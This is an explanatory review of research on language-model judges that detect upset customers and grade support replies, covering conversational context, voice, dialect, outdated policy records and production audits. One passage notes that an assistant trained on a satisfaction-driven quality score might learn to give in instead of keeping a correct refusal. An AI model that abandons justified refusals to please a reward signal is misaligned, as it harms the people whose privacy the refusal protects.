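| Assistant: "I can't share that address." | The customer wants a stranger's address and is furious at a correct refusal. | The customer wants to check the address on their own account. |

A judge could settle some of these cases by reading the earlier messages. Others depend on a purchase date or a fee schedule that the conversation may never mention. Supplying the missing material often works, but in several experiments it made the verdicts worse.

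### How often the surrounding conversation reverses a verdict

Researchers in content moderation studied this problem before language models became judges. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues had people label Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. Some labelers saw only the comment, and others also saw the previous post and the title of the discussion. In one experiment, 5% of the comments got the opposite label when people lacked the context. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) describes what is probably the same experiment, on 250 comments, and adds that most of the changes were from non-toxic to toxic once people saw the context, so people without it mostly erred by missing toxicity.

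A 5% miss rate can be serious for a support team. If customers are upset in 10% of conversations, a judge that misses upset customers in 5% of all conversations misses half of the upset customers.

Context can also make harsh words harmless. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) points out that people take on many roles, and that an audience may pay to see behavior that would be abusive elsewhere. Harmless cases in support chats are more ordinary, such as a customer who writes "holy shit, that fixed it" or retells an argument with a courier. A filter based on a list of swear words would flag both. A judge that reads the whole message can probably classify both correctly if the rubric includes a question about whom the words are aimed at.

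Irony and politeness are harder to interpret. "Great, thanks a lot" is unlikely to be sincere if the assistant has just closed an unsolved case, so a judge may detect the irony if its input shows that the case is unsolved. An angry customer who stays polite may leave no clue, like the courteous customers in Potteiger's study who then gave a rating of 1.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that context improved the toxicity classifiers of the time, although it changed some of the human labels. Those classifiers learned from labeled examples, few of which depended on context. Current language models don't need such training, but the result suggests that a model may not benefit from the context it is given.

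### What earlier messages add, and how they can mislead

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether the surrounding messages help to detect dissatisfaction. Users had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them, so the labels are self-reports. The English data contain 824 user messages from 107 conversations. A message counts as dissatisfied if it directly follows a marked reply, and 147 messages did, a base rate of 17.8%.

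The researchers gave each detection method the preceding reply alone, the user's message alone, both together, or the user's previous and current messages. One method used GPT-5.1 as a judge, which they instructed to label a message as dissatisfied whenever the user might feel that way, even if the user didn't say so.

Saito and colleagues scored the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve. A program sorts the messages from most to least suspicious and works down the list, recording precision and recall at each point. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about 17.8, the base rate.

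| Method | Preceding reply only | User's message only | Reply and message | User's previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples in the prompt | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| BERT-small | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Anomaly detector (Local Outlier Factor) | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

GPT-5.1 scored 25.9 when given only the user's message and no examples. Adding the reply that the user was reacting to lowered the score to 19.9, barely above chance. The score fell by almost as much when the model was given two examples.

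It takes some arithmetic to see what six points mean in practice. The prompt asked GPT-5.1 only for a 1 or a 0, so it could not rank the messages within each group. For a yes/no judge with recall *r* and precision *p* at base rate *b*, the standard calculation gives

$$\text{score} = r\,p + (1 - r)\,b$$

If the judge catches 60% of the dissatisfied messages, a score of 25.9 means about 31% precision, and a score of 19.9 means about 21%. At 21%, its flags are hardly better than random ones. The formula also shows why GPT-5.1's scores cannot be compared fairly with those of BERT-small, a small older model trained on part of the data. BERT-small gave each message a probability, which allows a much finer ranking.

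Saito and colleagues give an example of a message that GPT-5.1 misread as a sign of dissatisfaction only when it also saw the preceding reply. The reply explained how to write a search function, and the user answered with a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". After that reply, the code looks like an abrupt change of subject, and dissatisfied users sometimes change the subject.

A second possible reason is that the judge relied mostly on the assistant's reply. GPT-5.1 scored about the same with the reply and the message (19.9) as with the reply alone (20.3). It was supposed to detect the user's reaction, but it may have graded the reply and used that grade as its estimate of the user's reaction.

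The user's previous message was more useful, at least for the anomaly detectors, which turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how unusual it is. The score of the detector in the table rose from 20.0 to 32.8, and all four detectors that used the same OpenAI text representation improved, by 4 to 13 points. For example, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for an Apple Watch shop and replied to the result with "SHORTER". The word alone carries little information, but it stands out after a longer request. The dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect in this way averaged 10 words, compared with 28 for those that were easy to detect in every condition.

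A change of style is still only a clue to dissatisfaction. Another user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and wrote "5 more". The user had marked the list as dissatisfying, though most readers would probably conclude from the reply that the user liked it. GPT-5.1 or one of the other yes/no classifiers caught this, but the anomaly detectors missed it because the two messages are so alike.

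The previous message did not help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. Those samples were very small (29 messages in Spanish), so the difference may not be due to language. One Polish user, who was dissatisfied, repeated a whole request for a calculation of parliamentary seats because the reply had explained the method instead of doing the calculation. A Japanese user told the assistant "no" and corrected it about a television program, but had not marked the reply as dissatisfying.

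The English results also call for caution. Each test set contained about 250 messages, roughly 44 of which showed dissatisfaction, and messages from the same conversation could be split between the training and test data. Kim and colleagues published the underlying dataset in 2024, so the replies come from older versions of ChatGPT, whose failures were often more obvious than those of current models. The drop in GPT-5.1's score was statistically significant and appeared both with and without examples, but it concerns one model and one style of prompt.

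### An earlier study in which the full conversation helped

Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, found that context had the opposite effect. They studied 555 real conversations with an automated system that booked appointments and directed callers to the right department. Three experts at their company, Telepathy Labs, labeled about a third of the conversations as frustrated. GPT-4o's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for frustrated and non-frustrated conversations, was 0.67 when it saw only the user's last message and 0.86 when it saw the whole conversation.

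The result differed partly because the messages were so short. Users of the booking system averaged about three words per turn, so the last message often contained nothing to judge. In one exchange, a user explained that they could come only after 6 p.m. because of work, and the system offered its next free slot anyway. No single message expressed anger, but the exchange as a whole was frustrating. The company's existing detector looked for insults and other negative keywords. Every conversation it flagged did involve frustration, but it found only 1% of the frustrated conversations.

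The other reason is that the labels came from different sources. The experts at Telepathy Labs judged frustration from the conversation, while Saito and colleagues used self-reports. A judge that saw the same conversation as the experts had a better chance of agreeing with them, so the Telepathy Labs study doesn't show that the full conversation brought the judge closer to what the user felt. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48.

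Context also misled some methods in the booking study. An older model trained to detect sentiment had its score fall from 0.65 to 0.34 when it was given the full conversation, because it tended to react to the system's own apologies. It then labeled 89% of the calm conversations as frustrated. The language models handled apologies better but sometimes mistook a series of "no" answers for frustration when the user was only declining time slots.

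Adding two examples to the prompt also changed GPT-4o's judgments. Its recall for frustrated conversations fell from 96% to 66%, while its precision rose from 74% to 92%. Macro-F1 hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.84. At these rates, a team using the judge to route frustrated customers to staff would miss 34% of them instead of 4%, but would route fewer customers who weren't frustrated.

### What a transcript loses

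Many support conversations take place by phone, and a judge that reads a transcript cannot hear the voice. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested models that process audio directly. They used synthetic speech to create four versions of each of 353 tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. The task and speaker stayed the same across versions, so they could separate the effect of the voice from that of the words.

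Eight models were asked to ignore the content and label the tone as neutral or frustrated. When the voice was frustrated but the content was not, no model labeled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated. Ten people heard 15-second excerpts of 50 tasks in both voices and were right in 65.3% of their judgments, where guessing would give 50%. On the same excerpts, the models were right 48% to 50% of the time.

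The frustration was subtle even for people, who labeled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. Seven of the eight models detected strong acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips, so they can recognize obvious emotion in a voice. They missed the milder irritation of a person still trying to get help, which is probably more common in support calls than shouting.

The models relied on the words despite instructions not to. They labeled 40% to 75% of the clips with frustrated wording and a neutral voice as frustrated. Luo and colleagues also examined the internal states of two open models and found traces of the frustrated voice in the part that processes sound, but the signal was weaker by the time the models produced their answers. Better training might help the models use this signal in their verdicts, since some of the information is already inside them.

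For now, giving the judge a recording instead of a transcript may help little except on openly angry calls. The study tested only English speech from one speech generator, and real customers may sound different. But when a judge finds few upset callers from transcripts, that finding is based only on the callers' words.

### Dialects, slang and local definitions

A judge can also misinterpret a customer because people in the customer's region or group use words differently. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small models on 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. The models graded how toxic each statement was, and on average they agreed with the human label about 49% of the time. Their reported consistency across dialects was 96%.

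The 96% measures how close a model's accuracy on a dialect is to its accuracy on the standard language, so a model that was equally bad at both would score 100%. It doesn't show that the model gave a statement the same verdict in both versions. Machine translation or rule-based conversion also produced most of the dialect texts, and the human labels were for the English originals. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a model can be equally accurate across groups without being accurate. It also mentions the risk that a judge with a rubric for standard American English marks valid forms of African American English as mistakes. A judge can mistake company codes for errors for the same reason.

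Explaining an unfamiliar term can help a judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on whether users' requests were safe. One set of 194 English requests contained slang or references from after July 2024, which most of the judges were unlikely to know. Adding a short explanation of the term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. Explaining regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms.

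Changing what the judges counted as unsafe was much harder. The researchers rewrote the safety definition so that, for instance, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed about 5%. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. The judges were therefore mostly applying their own definition, which their high agreement with human labels had concealed.

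The same problem could affect a judge that detects upset customers. If a company defines "upset" to exclude swearing at a product, the judge may keep applying the word's everyday meaning. Alloula and colleagues partly fixed the problem by removing the word "safe" and asking the judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2, with the same definitions. The judges then followed the altered definitions more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. A support team could also try neutral labels, but nobody has shown that they help with judging customers' feelings as they do with safety.

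### Facts the judge cannot see

To tell whether a reply made sense, a judge often needs a document it was not shown. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the researchers added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

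The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, repeated this comparison on seven public datasets. In one, the task is to decide whether a document supports a claim. Three judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where chance is 0.5) of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge scored far higher with the document than any judge did without it. If a judge hasn't been given the refund policy, a team will usually gain more by supplying it than by paying for a better model.

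*No Free Labels* (2025) explains part of the remaining difference between models. In its study of 1,200 human-labeled answers, a judge's ability to answer a question was strongly connected to its ability to grade answers to that question. A stronger model can answer more questions about public facts and can therefore grade more answers without help.

A missing document does more harm when the assistant acts on the judge's criticism. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers to tasks with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% when the feedback came from a judge that could not see the task. Telling the models to revise without giving them feedback raised the share to 87%. In a later test, the judge saw the user's request but not the additional requirements, which a company might put in hidden instructions. Its feedback did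 nearly as much damage. A judge that sends replies back for rewriting should therefore have the same instructions as the assistant.

Judges can do this kind of grading poorly even when they have the documents. ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests how accurately judges evaluate answers using a supplied context. Alloula and colleagues report that the best judge reached only about 55% accuracy. That judge was OpenAI's o1, which is now an old model. Kumar and colleagues point out that the benchmark always supplies the context, so it doesn't measure how much the context helps.

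A judge may also be given the wrong documents. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a university policy assistant whose answers were judged by GPT-5.4, which was shown the passages the assistant had retrieved. The judge and people agreed moderately on whether answers were grounded in those passages (kappa 0.40), but much less on whether the answers were correct (kappa 0.14), where the judge was more generous. The paper attributes this to judges being lenient about accuracy. Another possible cause is that an answer can faithfully follow an irrelevant passage, and a judge that sees only that passage has little basis for marking the answer wrong.

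### When the supplied record is out of date

Companies change their policies, so the same answer can be right in May and wrong in July. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet technical standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which. The judge saw a question, such as which document specifies a certain protocol as of a given date, and an answer citing one document. It also saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. In 48 cases the answer cited a document that a newer one had already replaced.

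When the judges also received a correct record of replacements, each caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. A lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 errors involving those documents each judge caught.

| Judge | Document texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
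|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did better with no record than with an incomplete one. Gemini could recognize 23 of the errors from the texts, but it missed 22 of those when the record listed the old document as current. True statements in the record also misled the judges. When the record contained only the true statement "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught just 6 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

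With the warning, three of the judges again caught most of the cases they had stopped catching. The warning also brought back false alarms about old documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such documents with the warning and none without it. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts, without getting better at weighing them against the record. The numbers are small, and Shah and colleagues caution against using them to rank the judges.

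*Judging Against the Reference*, a January 2026 paper, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judge models to grade against the replacements. Even strong judges often failed to do so when the reference conflicted with their knowledge from training.

These results are compatible if judges follow supplied material mainly where their own knowledge is weak, as Alloula and colleagues found for slang. A judge usually has no knowledge of a company's internal policy, so it will probably accept whatever version it is given, even an outdated one. The judge is more likely to override the policy when the company's rule differs from common practice, for example when the company allows 10 days for returns and most shops allow 30.

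### When refusing is the right answer

If a customer demands a stranger's address and the assistant refuses, the reply makes sense, but the customer may well be upset. The team needs to judge the reply and the customer's reaction separately. With a single quality score that falls whenever the customer is angry, the refusal would get a lower score, and an assistant trained on that score might learn to give in.

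Measures of whether an answer stays within its sources have a related problem. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested questions that the available documents covered only in part, where a good answer gives the covered part and declines to answer the rest. On 20 responses with human labels, a judge with a rubric for such cases matched the human label on 19. The faithfulness score from RAGAS, an open-source evaluation tool, matched it on 15. The paper says this is not a flaw in RAGAS, because the tool measures something else. The gap is small, but a team whose assistant must often decline should check how its metric scores "I don't have that information".

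The judge's strictness also affected the results. When the researchers replaced Claude Haiku with the stronger Claude Sonnet as the judge, Sonnet found many more claims that went beyond the documents, and an apparent difference between the two assistants they were comparing disappeared.

A judge cannot tell a justified refusal from an evasive one by its wording. The answer about the cost of a second floor was as careful and polite as a correct refusal would have been. A judge would have to read the passages to see that the assistant had the information and failed to use it.

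### Which remedies help

The evidence is strongest for giving the judge the missing facts that the answer depended on. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, using only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall achieved with the full source. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. For a question about a refund, the judge probably needs the refund clause, the purchase date and today's date, and adding the rest of the policy manual would help little.

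Giving a judge material that only looks relevant can be worse than giving it none. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Adding a correct example summary alongside the news article that the judge was supposed to check against removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judge may have treated differences from the example as errors, even though an article can have many good summaries. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

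Alloula and colleagues found that irrelevant explanations of slang did almost no damage. However, they had shuffled the explanations among the requests, so most were probably easy to recognize as irrelevant. Last year's policy, or the policy for a different product, is a greater danger for a support team because nothing about it looks wrong.

Removing context is sometimes right, as GPT-5.1's results in the study by Saito and colleagues suggest, but the booking study shows that it can also remove the only evidence. A team can test which applies to its customers by running the judge on the customer's messages alone and on the full conversation, then comparing both sets of verdicts with customers' ratings. Comparing them instead with labels from people who read the full conversation would favor the full-conversation verdicts, for the reason given above.

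A judge needs less context to answer a narrower question. Instead of asking whether a customer was upset, the team can ask whether the customer expressed anger, and then whether the anger was aimed at the reply, the product, the policy or another person. Kumar and colleagues found that telling the judge the exact requirements reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other addition they tested. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced them from 3.36 to 2.88. These figures depend partly on another language model that matched the complaints to known errors, and most of the researchers' advance numerical predictions failed, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

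The last remedy is to let the judge answer "cannot tell". Shah and colleagues tried something close to this by adding a code for cases where the record and the texts disagreed or where the judge could not confirm that a document was current. Gemini used the code for 14 of the 24 errors missing from the record and almost never on correct answers. Gemma used it for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. A team can't assume that a judge will use such an option just because the prompt allows it. If the team knows which item is missing, such as a purchase date, a program can check for it and record "cannot tell" without the judge. The team should report these cases separately instead of dropping them.

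### Failures that more context cannot repair

Even a judge with every file the company has would have to guess at some information. Some of it doesn't exist yet when the judge reads the conversation. If the assistant promises a refund by Friday, no document available on Wednesday can show whether the money will arrive. Other information existed but nobody recorded it, such as what a shop employee told the customer in person.

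Extra context also does not determine what the team wants to measure. A correct refusal that infuriates a customer is a failure if the target is satisfaction and a success if the target is compliance with privacy rules. Someone at the company has to choose the target before the judge can apply it.

People also differ in ways that their messages don't show. Saito and colleagues found nearly identical messages from dissatisfied and contented users. Users' earlier ratings might help to tell these users apart, as they did in the study by Wang and colleagues, but a longer transcript of the same conversation might not.

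Dissatisfaction is hardest to judge when the user says nothing more. Saito and colleagues had to exclude 50 of the 157 English conversations from their analysis because the user had marked a reply as dissatisfying and then stopped writing. In those conversations, a judge would have had only the reply to read. Given only the reply, GPT-5.1 scored 20.3, where chance was 17.8.

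## Reports from judges in running systems

Most of the studies so far set up a judge to test it. Companies that already run one use its verdicts to fill dashboards, block replies or decide what other models learn from, often without having compared them with human labels. A few teams have published such a comparison. Others describe how they look for unhappy users but give no error rates, so their reports are evidence of what companies do but only weak evidence of how well it works.

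### A judge that nobody had checked

In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) checked a judge that was already in use. A text-to-SQL system turns a plain-English question into a database query written in SQL. Their pipeline produces test questions about a table of telecom customers. One model writes a question, three others independently write queries for it, and a debate stage deals with cases where the results differ. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the question, the query, a description of the table and the first ten rows of the result, and decides whether the query answers the question.

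The output controls an internal tool with about 30 daily users and feeds the data on which the company trains its own models, so a bad judge does damage in several places. The audit began when analysts who reviewed the judge's flags kept finding good queries among them. Two of the researchers then labeled 234 pairs of questions and queries, most of which the judge had flagged. Their published rates imply these counts:

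| | People: wrong query | People: correct query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 36 | 148 | 184 |
| Judge passes it | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 42 | 192 | 234 |

The judge rejected 77% of the correct queries, and its kappa was 0.04. About 20% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with 18% of all queries in the sample, so a flag gave the team almost no information.

On 200 other pairs, which the researchers describe as a uniformly random sample, the same judge had a kappa of 0.42. A team needs both figures. The first sample is full of the judge's own flags, so it helps show how the judge fails but greatly exaggerates how often. The random sample is closer to the judge's ordinary work, but it may contain too few false flags to reveal their cause. A team with only the 0.42 might have accepted it as moderate agreement and never found the fault behind most of the false flags.

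The random sample contains exactly 140 pairs that a later judge, Qwen3.6-27B, labeled faithful, 20 slightly flawed and 40 unfaithful. Qwen labeled only about 10% of the larger pool unfaithful, so a random 200 should have included around 21 such pairs. The researchers probably drew a fixed number from each class instead. If so, wrong queries are about twice as common in this sample as in normal traffic, and the old judge's kappa in normal use may be lower than 0.42.

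The human labels look sound. An outside annotator, who saw neither the researchers' labels nor the models' verdicts, agreed with the researchers on 95.7% of the 234 pairs.

### How valid codes became errors

One column of the customer table holds a letter code related to income. The valid codes include A, B, C, D, E ("other") and z ("not provided").

Suppose the question is how many customers have each code. A correct query returns a row for every code, including E and z. When those two rows appear in the preview, the judge rejects the query for "including invalid grades", although nothing in the question excludes any codes. The judge treats only A to D as valid, presumably because of grading scales in its training data.

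The judge was missing a fact about the company's data, like the judges in the previous section that weren't given a refund policy. But here the extra material that triggered the mistake was accurate and relevant. A support team's judge could make the same kind of mistake if given an order record with an unexplained status code.

Liu and colleagues attribute 98 of the 148 false flags (66%) to this fault. That share is uncertain because a second coder put only 68% of the 98 in the same category. Both coders agreed on about 67, which is still a lot of errors for one misunderstanding. The second coder was GPT-4o-mini, the model that had made the mistakes, although the paper describes it as different from every judge under audit.

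### Rewriting the prompt or replacing the judge

The researchers tried four new prompts with the old model. In the table, over-flagging is the share of correct queries that were flagged, and under-flagging is the share of wrong queries that were not.

| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | Kappa | Over-flagging | Under-flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| Think step by step | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
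| Explicit rubric | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
| No result preview | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Flag only a violation of a stated constraint | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |

Hiding the preview worked best, removing 93 of the 98 false flags about codes. But the judge now passed about 25 of the 42 wrong queries, up from 6. For a company that trains models on the results, those extra wrong queries may well be worse than the false alarms. This judge agreed with people on about 84% of the sample, while one that passed everything would have agreed on 82%.

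Even the rise from 0.04 to 0.37 comes partly from the sampling. The sample consists mostly of queries that the original prompt flagged, so almost any change to the prompt would reduce the number of flags. The researchers tested the new prompts only on this sample, so nobody knows whether the best one beats the original's 0.42 on the other sample. Adding a list of the valid codes seems the most direct remedy, but none of the four prompts included one.

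Replacing the model helped much more.

| Judge, original prompt | Kappa, enriched sample | Kappa, random sample | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The enriched sample is unfair to GPT-4o-mini because that model's flags determined what went into it. The newer models still beat it easily on the other sample, which is fairer. Qwen, an open model that the company runs on its own hardware, now handles routine traffic. Its cost depends on the price of computing time, but even at five times the assumed price it would cost about a sixtieth as much as Opus. In a separate set of 96 cases where Qwen and Opus gave different verdicts, people agreed with Qwen 57 times and with Opus 39 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

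The researchers then combined GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini. When a flag from either judge was enough, kappa fell from 0.63 for GPT-5.4-mini alone to 0.07, because the pair kept all of GPT-4o-mini's false alarms. When both had to flag a query, kappa was 0.57, a drop small enough to be noise. Where the two disagreed, GPT-5.4-mini was right 142 times and GPT-4o-mini 12 times, though the sample was built from GPT-4o-mini's flags, which makes the count more lopsided than it would normally be. Liu and colleagues suggest counting such disagreements before adding a judge to a panel, since a judge that is wrong in nearly all of them would add mostly mistakes.

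Three stronger judges, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus, did better under a rule that accepts a verdict only when all three agree and leaves the other cases to people. They reached a kappa of 0.79 on the 89.7% of cases they agreed on. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't show that the panel judges queries better than one model, because the 0.79 excludes the disputed cases. With a majority vote on every case, the same three reached 0.73, hardly more than Qwen's 0.72.

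The paper's appendix reports a cheaper alternative, which is a single judge told to think step by step. Qwen reached 0.79 this way on all 234 cases, and so did Opus. The margins of error are wide, and 0.79 was the best result among several prompts, so it may not hold up elsewhere. But a team should probably try that one-line change before paying $31 per 1,000 verdicts for three judges, plus $15 to $30 for the people who settle the disputes.

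The company now repeats the audit whenever the table's structure or the judge model changes. Agreement on one database is a poor guide to agreement on another. Opus wrongly flagged 1.6% of correct queries on the telecom data and 7.5% on a finance database.

### Errors in the experts' answers

The finance questions also produced the audit's clearest success. They come from BIRD, a public text-to-SQL benchmark in which experts wrote the reference queries. The researchers had the four judges check the reference queries for 106 questions, then read the 65 that at least one judge had flagged. They found 27 clear errors, 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. An outside annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors, so 22% to 25% of the reference queries were probably wrong.

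Some of the errors are easy to verify. One question asks about a date in 1998, but the reference query looks up a date in August 1997. Another asks for the oldest person, but the reference query returns the youngest. A system that answered these questions correctly would have lost points on the benchmark.

Qwen flagged 85% of the 27 errors and GPT-4o-mini 48%. Nobody read the 41 queries that every judge passed, so they may contain more errors, and these percentages could overstate how much the judges find. A third of the flagged queries had nothing wrong with them, but this did little harm because people made the final decision. A support team could use a judge in the same way on its own file of model replies, where an outdated price or deadline can go unnoticed for years.

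### Why some teams report false alarms and others missed failures

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, reports raising the kappa of its AI assistant's judges from 0.02 to 0.61 by repeatedly revising their prompts. Its human graders agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.69. Prompt changes helped far more there than in the text-to-SQL audit, but the models, tasks and samples all differ. Repeatedly revising a prompt against the same labels may also fit it to those particular conversations, so the final version needs testing on new ones. Shopify also describes a check that randomly replaces the judge with a person to see whether anyone can tell which grader was the judge.

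*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 judges that run in production at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. The team found that the main problem with a mature set of judges is false alarms. Once the product is good, real failures are rare, and even a false-alarm rate of 1% produces more flags than analysts can read.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a real failure, and a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. In 100,000 replies, it would raise 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its flags would be correct. If 21 such judges made their mistakes independently, 19% of good replies would get at least one flag.

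MagicSchool uses panels of judges for its critical cases, but it stops as soon as one judge passes the reply. It raises an alarm only if every judge rejects the reply, so checking most replies costs little more than running a single judge. However, one lenient judge can let a failure through. To guard against this, the team keeps a pool of severe failures that the judges should always catch, and uses it to test whether a more lenient prompt has become too lenient.

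*Catching One in Five* (2026) found the opposite problem in agents that carry out transactions over several turns. The judge caught only about one in five of the defects that human reviewers found. To explain what the judge misses, the paper distinguishes defects that are visible in one turn from those that a reader can find only by keeping track of the conversation's state. For example, a customer might change the delivery address in the third message, and the assistant might confirm the old one in the eighth, in a reply that looks fine by itself.

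These reports differ partly because their reviewers read different conversations. Reviewers who read only flagged cases see the judge's false alarms but none of its misses. The text-to-SQL audit began this way and found that its judge flagged too much. *Catching One in Five* compared its judge with a human review that did not depend on the judge's flags. MagicSchool's pool of severe failures is a partial substitute for such a review, but it can contain only the kinds of failure that the team already knows about.

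### Claude Code's list of angry words

Besides judging whether answers are correct, many companies watch for signs that the user is having trouble. The simplest detector of these signs doesn't use a language model.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked roughly 512,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its coding assistant. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code scans users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log a match as a sign of negativity. The scan uses a regular expression, a decades-old way of searching text for fixed patterns.

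Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the leak, told Scientific American that a regular expression costs practically nothing to run, while a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. Kim said the result is a measure of the product's health, showing whether frustration rises or falls between releases, and doesn't change how the assistant responds. Schäfer, whose distress prompt appeared earlier, reports that Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, has shared a chart of users' swearing.

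A reader posted the pattern in the comments on Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026). It includes "wtf", "so frustrating" and "damn it", as well as the ordinary words "horrible" and "awful". A programmer who asks the assistant to clean up a colleague's awful code would therefore count as negative. Another reader gave the example of a happy user who writes "wtf! It is working!", who would also count as negative. The pattern catches "fuck you" and "what the fuck" but misses "fuck, it crashed again". It contains only English expressions and cannot detect a polite complaint.

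The pattern can still be useful for comparing releases, but the comparison fails if the users change, for example because a release brings in many people who write in Japanese. Using the pattern to decide how to treat an individual user would be much worse. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used in other parts of a product.

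### Is swearing unambiguous?

Schäfer calls swearing at an AI system a "high-signal, zero-ambiguity event" and argues that when it happens, something went wrong. Two readers will rarely disagree about whether a message contains an expletive, but its meaning is less certain.

*Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) reviews research on why people swear. In one study, people most often reported anger, frustration and humor around cursing. Other studies found that people swear to be funny or to feel part of a group. They may do this less with a support assistant than with friends, but a message like "wtf! It is working!" is plausible.

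People may also swear at machines for fun. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) asks whether users who swear are really upset or "just 'playing' in some way". It cites a study of the chatbot Jabberwacky in which about 10% of users' words related to insults or offensive language. Jabberwacky existed to entertain, so its users had little reason to be upset with it.

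The same paper offers what it calls circumstantial evidence for Schäfer's view. In Australia in 2002, callers seemed content with an automated taxi service but often ended up swearing at an automated line for paying road tolls. If the pattern was real, swearing distinguished a bad system from a good one, though it could not show what was wrong in any one call.

Even when the user is truly angry, the assistant may not be at fault, as with the customer who swore about a feature that had been broken for weeks. The detector also needs a threshold, though Schäfer writes that the signal requires neither inference nor a threshold. Looking only for expletives would require neither, but the published prompt also counts intense frustration without profanity, so it has to separate "this is absolutely useless", which counts, from "this is so annoying", which doesn't.

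The claim is therefore too strong, but Schäfer's advice to read a handful of the flagged conversations each week is sound, because a reader can quickly tell a joke from a broken product. A company could test the claim by reading 100 conversations with swearing and counting how many contain a bad reply. Neither Anthropic nor Langfuse appears to have published such a count.

### Other signs in the user's next message

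Besides swearing, Schäfer publishes yes/no prompts for three other events: disagreement with the reply, a request outside the assistant's scope, and a sign that the answer was insufficient. The disagreement prompt covers users who say the assistant misunderstood, who can't find the button it mentioned, or who followed the steps without success. It would also cover the customer in the distress prompt's example who says the suggestion still didn't work and asks for a person. It excludes complaints about the product that don't reject the reply, so it comes closer than the swearing detector to measuring the assistant's own mistakes.

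The prompt for insufficient answers is less reliable in principle. It counts "tell me more about that" as a sign that the reply fell short, but a user who liked the reply might write the same thing.

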